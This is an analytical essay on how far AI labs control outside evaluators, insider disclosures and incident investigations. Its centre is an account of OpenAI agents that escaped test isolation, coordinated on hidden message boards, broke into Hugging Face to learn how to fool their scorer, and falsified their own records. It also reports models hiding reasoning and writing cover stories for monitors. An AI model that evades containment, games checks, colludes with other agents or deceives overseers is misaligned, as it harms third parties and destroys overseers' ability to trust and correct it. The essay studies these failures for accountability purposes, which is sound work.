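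Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both labs still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. The Reuters story can't have caused the change, because it came out five days later, though reporters' questions might have contributed. People in a negotiation also have a motive to describe the other side's demands unflatteringly, but neither company denied wanting some power to review reports.

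Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. Anthropic kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms were getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking a right to sign off on entire reports. Its usual practice was to take out confidential details, and evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

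Anthropic's explanation is partly convincing, because a new evaluator could easily mistake a quirk of the test for a danger in the model, and the company would be well placed to notice. But the company could point out such errors without having a right to sign off. The evaluator could send a draft, read the company's objections, and decide what to change, as METR did with its Anthropic reviews. The rule also gives the company the most power over the evaluators who know it least. Accenture, the one Anthropic pays, would presumably be among them.

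Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which labs apparently already let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be a remarkable concession and is inconsistent with the redaction rights both labs describe, so it is safer to give this claim little weight.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company would have no veto over METR's published conclusions. EconoTimes emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both were right, and the November assessment showed the combined effect of these terms, as METR was free to state its conclusions but some of the evidence was missing.

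### The labs' case for secrecy

Besides their reputations, labs have trade secrets and safeguards to protect. A tester who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and one who can study its safety filters learns how to get around them. Someone who evaluates several labs could remember how one team solved a problem and unintentionally pass that knowledge to another. Companies preparing to sell shares at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars will be especially careful about these risks.

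Anthropic said it made cuts to METR's assessment because the details could speed up rivals. This is also a safety argument, because if Anthropic had found a way to make AI research twice as fast, publishing the method would help every rival do the same. The people most worried about fast progress have the most reason to oppose that.

The same fact is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk, though. The amount of computing power a lab uses for a model would interest a competitor, but an evaluator also needs that figure to tell whether progress came from better ideas or more computing power. Another person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The side with the right to redact will usually win those arguments.

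*Expanding External Access* argues that labs can manage most of these dangers with methods that other industries already use. They can give testers temporary accounts, let them see only what their task requires, log every file they open, and have them read sensitive papers in a supervised room. Evaluators can also protect information themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

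These measures reduce leaks but take up lab staff time, and they do not address the labs' wish to keep facts out of a published report. The paper's list of risks from wider access includes damage to the company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. That harm is real, but the public has no reason to want the lab protected from it.

Some of the proposed protections would also weaken the evaluation. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a rushed safety test will hesitate if a colleague is in the room to watch. A ban on embedding at two labs would stop one team from comparing them closely, and there are few experienced teams. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and could not have produced its *Frontier Risk Report* if it had been allowed only one client.

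### Borrowed credibility

A lab that lets in an outside tester can say that independent experts have examined its model, whatever the terms were. Its system card may use "external testing" for either a week of asking questions or eleven weeks of reading internal documents, and most customers won't know the difference. METR calls its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, done before the model's release in 2026, "independent", which is accurate about who did the work but doesn't indicate how much the testers could see.

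The testers have tried to limit this effect. In 2024 METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited any lab or was holding one to account. GPT-4's system card also said that taking part in the tests was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans. These warnings probably reach fewer people than the headline that experts tested the model. It would help if system cards stated, beside each outside result, the access level, how many days the testers had and the lab's rights over the text. This would take a line or two.

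Gyges thinks the trouble goes beyond labelling. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff for that role and that a bank, unlike an AI lab, can't send its supervisors away. METR was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who normally have to step aside if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

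It is fair to hold AI evaluators to accountants' standard of independence, but only a few hundred people are qualified to evaluate AI, compared with hundreds of thousands of qualified accountants. Many of these evaluators learned the subject alongside people who now work at the labs. Barring everyone with friends at the labs would make the remaining pool more independent but less knowledgeable. It would be easier to keep particular people off particular reviews. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, for example, bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems.

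Transluce also publishes funding figures that most evaluators do not. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. A donor at Anthropic may well want stricter scrutiny of AI, including of their own employer. But much of their wealth may be in Anthropic shares, so Transluce's income could fall if the company did badly. Transluce now works inside OpenAI, so it also has to consider how criticising OpenAI would look when staff at OpenAI's main rival provide about a third of its revenue. Its policy requires it to disclose such funding alongside its results.

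The case of FrontierMath shows why disclosure matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced this set of difficult mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI did not disclose until after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved.

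Epoch AI said that its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that it was holding some back to check. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December score of 25% need not mean that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had used more computing power in December and the two tests used different sets of problems. But people who had taken the 25% as an independent result had not known that OpenAI had paid for the test.

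## An investigation by invitation: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model using computer tools to do a task. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many got around these limits and found each other. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and take credentials and some private data. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, and the company did not find out for a week.

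The public first learned of the attack on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company and that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had exposed its data. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible.

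### Two days that became six

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, joined them as a contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms of the agreement and a dated account of the process, so readers can see more clearly than usual how the agreement worked.

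OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models but did not pay them. METR hardly needed the money. That August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. But it needed OpenAI's permission because the evidence was on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been passing each other unauthorised messages during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The inquiry also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, how the company had handled the incident, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents had used the same messages to attack anyone else.

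Within those limits, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misconduct. The question was fair, and the test had contributed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question could also shift some of the blame onto the people who wrote the test, and the agreement included no question about OpenAI's own response.

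The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they requested records from OpenAI's staff. On the first, two-day visit, they received about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August the investigators asked for a much broader set, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could tell readers that it was incomplete. OpenAI accepted because collecting the rest would have taken much longer.

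On a second visit, they checked how incomplete the set of transcripts was. They took 100 of the agents' messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search, then repeated the exercise on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

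The investigators had described this limitation in their draft of 7 August, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit to fix it. This time the company gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the agent behind another six.

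The investigators learned only on this last visit, from the extra transcripts, that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. If they had published in early August, they would have missed this, however careful they were with the evidence they had. They had no right to demand more data, but they could publish a caveat about its absence, and that seems to have been enough to get it.

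The investigators still could not question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. That was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model would behave in other situations.

There were also far too many transcripts for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had to hand most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed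 if it had. They judged that they could not have completed an investigation of this size in the time they had without using AI.

### OpenAI's comments on the draft

The investigators could describe the scope and conditions of their work in general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators stated at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to mention it, the investigators could have changed this statement to warn readers.

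Some of the cuts limited what other researchers could check. The private version contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the research model, which is the first information a researcher would need to work out why the model behaved so badly.

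OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions. It responded to four drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes may well have improved the text, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the investigators did, but readers cannot tell because the earlier drafts are private. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators published theirs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand or checked its claims.

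In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admitted, as outsiders who depend on access seldom do, that they wanted to keep good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

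In the repeated-exchange model, a reporter holds back a story to protect future access. The investigators here acknowledged giving some weight to the same concern, though they were thinking about other people's access as well as their own. They did not say which judgement calls they meant, so their admission is good evidence that the pressure exists, but not of how much it changed the text. They deserve credit for disclosing it, since nobody outside could have found out.

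### Who told the public what

The two August reports came after six weeks of partial disclosures from the companies and the press. Reuters reported on 24 July that, according to its sources, OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cited the story in a letter to Congress. OpenAI confirmed the delay in its August report.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What the public learned |
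|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI system of unknown origin had broken in and reached internal data and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had done it during a test, to get the solutions |
| 24 July | Reuters, from unnamed sources | OpenAI had not noticed for a week |
| 28 July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical timeline of the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The main model was a research prototype, and agents had also got into accounts on four other services |
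| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used hidden message boards since May and had broken into OpenAI's own systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The company had missed several earlier warnings |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | How many agents took part, what they wanted, and that some had falsified records |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave more technical detail than OpenAI, the company responsible, and gave it sooner. When Hugging Face's timeline came out, Willison (2026) called it "extremely detailed" and noted that people were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had escaped. Fortune made the same comparison in its headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). A few days earlier, reporters had asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the incident at a media round table. According to Fortune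 (2026), he dodged the questions and said the company was still investigating. That was true, and a company that speaks too early may have to correct itself, but the reporters learned almost nothing from their access to one of OpenAI's most senior people.

OpenAI's first account also left out unflattering details. In July it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but not when. Its August report gave the dates. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents posting messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system and took that system offline. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents'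 new escape began the next day.

OpenAI itself disclosed these embarrassing facts and conceded that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The outside investigators could not have published these facts, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. OpenAI's disclosure counts against the idea that a lab's own documents will always leave out the worst parts. But no independent investigator has publicly checked its account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as an adviser to the company and its lawyers.

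### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Readers learned that hundreds of agents had organised themselves, assigned each other work, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had written in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and in August it still said they were looking for solutions and other useful material. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for getting the answer in a forbidden way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the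 scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

A developer can deal with agents that steal answers by keeping the answers somewhere safer. Agents that work together to deceive whoever checks their work are a greater threat, because developers rely on such checks to detect every other kind of misconduct. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, although the ones investigators found were all small tests.

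Some findings were less alarming. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that anyone had rewritten past records by 13 July. But the agents usually knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and this seldom stopped them. They didn't try to alert any human, and rarely considered it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not published the prompt it gave the agents and did not answer a question about this. OpenAI's report also left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat and, unlike Hugging Face's report, contained no code. The wording of the prompt could affect who deserves the blame, since staff might have encouraged the agents to try anything. According to a summary by Wijk and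 colleagues, the agents were instructed to use only the intended method and warned that they would fail otherwise. That makes careless encouragement less likely, but readers have to trust the summary.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites media reports suggesting that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to an incident like this one. Wijk and colleagues could not examine that claim, because the inquiry's terms excluded the causes of the behaviour in training.

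### How independent was it?

Critics of the terms argued that the team was too small and its brief too narrow. They said OpenAI had chosen which part of a much longer series of break-ins the outsiders could examine, had kept them from testing the main model, and could cut their text. Some also objected that the investigators had relied on a model that took part in the attack. The harshest said nobody should call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI got credit for inviting scrutiny and could decline to invite the same people next time. Several of these critics praised the investigators' work and blamed the company.

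The investigators were much more positive. METR said in a statement, quoted by Forlini, that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. Investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to praise the company, and Wijk and colleagues had admitted to thinking about future invitations. But their account of the process supports much of the praise. OpenAI extended the visit twice, let them interview nine researchers in some depth, and supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that made the incident look worse. It could have stopped after the first two days if it had only wanted a favourable report.

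METR also kept its access after publishing the report. In October, it published the weaknesses it had helped to find in OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents, and in November OpenAI let METR into its offices. This could mean that OpenAI tolerates criticism or only that this criticism was mild, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal describing what a fuller inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR says the researchers should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar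 incidents. A still deeper inquiry would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away.

The investigators at OpenAI got the interviews and eventually nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the main model or look for causes in the training data. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, so the August report is a reasonable first stage. Nobody has announced a second stage that would examine the causes.

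Members of Congress have asked about some of what the inquiry left out. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent Altman 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, with answers due by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter on 9 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident, similar patterns across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents. Senators can ask about any subject, including those OpenAI has put out of scope, but they would still need someone with technical knowledge and access to check the answers.

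### If Hugging Face had kept quiet

OpenAI would probably have learned of the attack anyway. The alert that led it to investigate, on 19 July, was about strange activity on its own systems and had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company, which recognised the credentials. These steps did not require a public announcement, though they would have been harder if Hugging Face had not detected the break-in on its own.

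It is much less certain that the public would have learned of it. OpenAI admitted the connection the day after finding it, but by then Hugging Face had publicly described the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Two earlier events give reason for doubt. In May, agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials without permission, and in June they took control of an internal system at OpenAI. No victim announced either event, and the public heard nothing about them until August.

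OpenAI may not have been deliberately hiding these events. It reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the agents' messages, and it told the maker of the compromised software about a flaw on 6 July. If the leaders did not recognise the incident, they could not have disclosed it, so waiting for labs to come forward would miss incidents even at an honest company. The outside inquiry would probably not have happened without OpenAI's public admission, since OpenAI announced the inquiry only afterwards.

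Hugging Face was also unusually free to speak. When it published its notice, it did not know that the attacker belonged to a company it might want to work with. By the end of July, OpenAI had given it access to a restricted programme for defenders and had contributed to its technical timeline. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, still called for openness and wanted the details released for the industry to study. A smaller company that relied on OpenAI's models might have preferred to settle the matter privately.

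Access can reveal incidents that have no outside victim to report them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, before the attack, documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR (2026) graded the incidents by how far each agent had overstepped its limits and what it had done to avoid detection. The public knows about these incidents because four companies agreed to share information. We can't tell from the count how common such incidents are, or what happens at companies that did not take part.

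The other victims in July have received much less attention than Hugging Face. One was a user of an online storage service, whose account the agents used from 9 to 13 July to store files for the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to the service, which it calls only "Organization 1".

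## What company staff may publish, and what gets out without permission

An AI lab's employees can see much of what outsiders have to ask for, such as which test went badly and who argued against a launch. But they need the company's consent to publish any of it, and their contracts may bind them for years after they leave.

### Review of staff research

Most companies check their scientists' papers for trade secrets before publication. In June 2020, Google added another check for subjects it considered sensitive. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that Google used internal web pages to instruct researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up topics such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. VOA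 Learning English lists others, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dave and Dastin of Reuters learned that a senior manager told the researchers behind a study on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges, so the request may have been milder than the phrase suggests. Google declined to comment.

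Company review is especially hard for outsiders to notice when it happens before the research starts. A researcher who drops a subject after talking to the lawyers never writes a draft, whereas one whose finished paper is cut by a reviewer still has the draft and may complain.

The best-known dispute over a finished paper happened at Google that December. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that without an answer she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

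Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru's team had submitted the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those would be fair complaints from a journal referee, but Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google applied an unusual standard to a critical paper. The paper came out anyway in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

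Google DeepMind later tightened its own rules, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and several approvals before publication. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. It also had an obvious commercial reason for caution, because Google researchers had published the design that ChatGPT and its rivals are built on.

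The scientists said the company had also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, which protecting a design does not explain. More surprisingly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If rival labs avoid embarrassing each other, the public will learn less from their competition than one might expect. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company did not block papers on security flaws.

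Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that the research team was torn between rigorous work and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on a report in WIRED. Four unnamed WIRED sources said at least two people had quit because OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, according to Landymore in Futurism.

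OpenAI brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as raise problems, because it was releasing the technology as well as studying it. Kwon's view is reasonable for an executive, but it is also a reason to read the company's economic papers differently from a university's. None of this shows that OpenAI has an unpublished study predicting mass unemployment, and nobody has said what the withheld findings were.

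The evidence in all these cases comes mainly from unhappy or unnamed staff, and no company publishes a count of the papers its reviewers stopped. Labs publish some results that reflect badly on them, such as Anthropic's experiment in which Claude attempted blackmail. The disputed papers were more about comparisons to a rival, social harm or politics than about startling behaviour by a model. That may be a pattern, but a handful of cases at two companies cannot establish it.

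### Contracts on speech

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

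OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, one of them signed by Altman. OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Anthropic later admitted that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

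While the terms were secret, readers could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had signed or because they had no complaint.

Former employees who can speak provide facts that a lab has little reason to publish. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), and that only about 16 of them remained. He described people "individually giving up". This was one critic's count, and some of those who left may have found better jobs.

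In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked the companies to drop such contract terms, to set up an anonymous way to warn boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure when other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

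The signatories also complained that whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. This gap mostly remains in American law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that agents might escape a test and reach Hugging Face, and told the government. They find it unclear whether any existing law would have protected that employee's job.

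California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff warnings only if they concern dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, or breaches of SB 53 itself. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who came across a problem during other work might have no protection.

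In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties proposed a broader federal rule, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would bar employers from punishing staff who report violations or security vulnerabilities. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would also protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one had broken a law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 supporting groups and argues that restrictive severance terms and NDAs discourage people from reporting. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August, as was a third version in a draft called the Great American AI Act.

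California's law and Grassley's bill protect people who tell a manager or a government official, but not people who go to a newspaper, so the public would benefit only if the official acted or published something. The EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, protects some people who go public, usually after an official report has brought no result.

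No law can make it obvious why a company fired someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues with doubts of their own may decide that raising them is too risky.

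### Moving between evaluators and labs

A job offer can also make people more careful about what they say. In 2026, a METR researcher who was about to join OpenAI to study how fast AI might improve itself published a list of blunt opinions, partly because they "might be difficult to express later". One was that OpenAI lacked the thoughtfulness needed to build superhuman AI responsibly. The researcher had signed no non-disparagement agreement, although the offer letter referred to internal policies that new staff could not read before signing. Most people find it awkward to criticise their employer even when no contract forbids it.

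The researcher planned to leave or change teams if OpenAI didn't let the team publish anything meaningful within four to six months. Friends and colleagues still objected, mostly because a better understanding of what speeds up AI research would help OpenAI speed it up. One critic worried instead that if a job at an evaluator is a good way to get hired by a lab, evaluators have a reason to write reports that labs like.

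Researchers have tested this worry in finance. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that credit-rating analysts who later took jobs with companies they had rated inflated those companies' ratings before leaving, but not the ratings of other companies they covered. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had tended to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skill.

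Either pattern could appear in AI. A lab hiring a tester will be impressed by someone who breaks into its monitoring system, so such testers may have little reason to go easy. An overall judgement that a lab's risk is "low" is more like a credit rating. Nobody has studied AI evaluators in this way, and there may be too few of them for a study to find much.

People also move from AI companies to outside evaluators. Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI, now works at METR on measuring AI's abilities and self-improvement, according to its staff profile *Tom Cunningham*. Such hires help evaluators because former insiders know which records to ask for. But a former insider may still owe the lab confidentiality, and may have a grievance against it.

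### Two accounts of a cancelled launch

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI confirmed this later the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, gives both accounts.

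Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The Journal reported that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Both accounts appear to describe the same behaviour, but someone who read only Jain's might picture a model that writes poor summaries.

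OpenAI itself supplied part of the fuller account, although this looks like a leak exposing a euphemism. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) notes that Jain spoke to the Journal on the record, and Ray reports that Jain told the media about what the company viewed as high levels of deception. The mild phrase still appeared in headlines, including Ray's and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

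The Journal's main contribution was probably to make OpenAI explain itself, since a company can cancel a launch without saying anything. The explanation also did OpenAI some good, because it showed the company holding back a product on safety grounds in the same month that Altman had joined calls for a slower pace of development.

The Reuters story does not give a figure for how often the model misled people or report whether OpenAI's staff kept using it. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release, but mentioned the "extremely high bar" only in relation to users. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased, so the standard for internal use matters to people outside the company.

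### Two dozen unnamed sources

Two months later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, and whether to train new ones at all.

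Axios heard this without an invitation from any lab. It concerns a slow technical problem as well as a quarrel, which suggests that insiders leak more than gossip. The Hugging Face incident makes it more believable, and in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that staff held these fears. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

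The article doesn't show how widespread the fears are. Its two dozen sources are a small number compared with the thousands who work at the two companies, some were outsiders, and worried staff are the most likely to talk to a reporter. The sources also disagreed, with some thinking the problem could be fixed. An anonymous survey of all research staff would be much more informative, and either company could run one and publish the results.

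The sources' doubts got less attention as other people repeated the story. Axios's own headline called the models "too powerful to ever release". Within hours, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) presented a debate as terror. A lab might object to the tone, but a report that its secret models are frighteningly powerful could also please investors, as the earlier discussion of dangerous findings as advertising suggests.

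### Papers from a lawsuit

A lawsuit can lead a company to release internal documents that employees would be unlikely to leak. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. OpenAI denied this and, that March, released emails from its early years in its defence. In one from January 2016, eight years earlier, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as the company got closer to building powerful AI. Musk agreed. Less than a month before that email, OpenAI had announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

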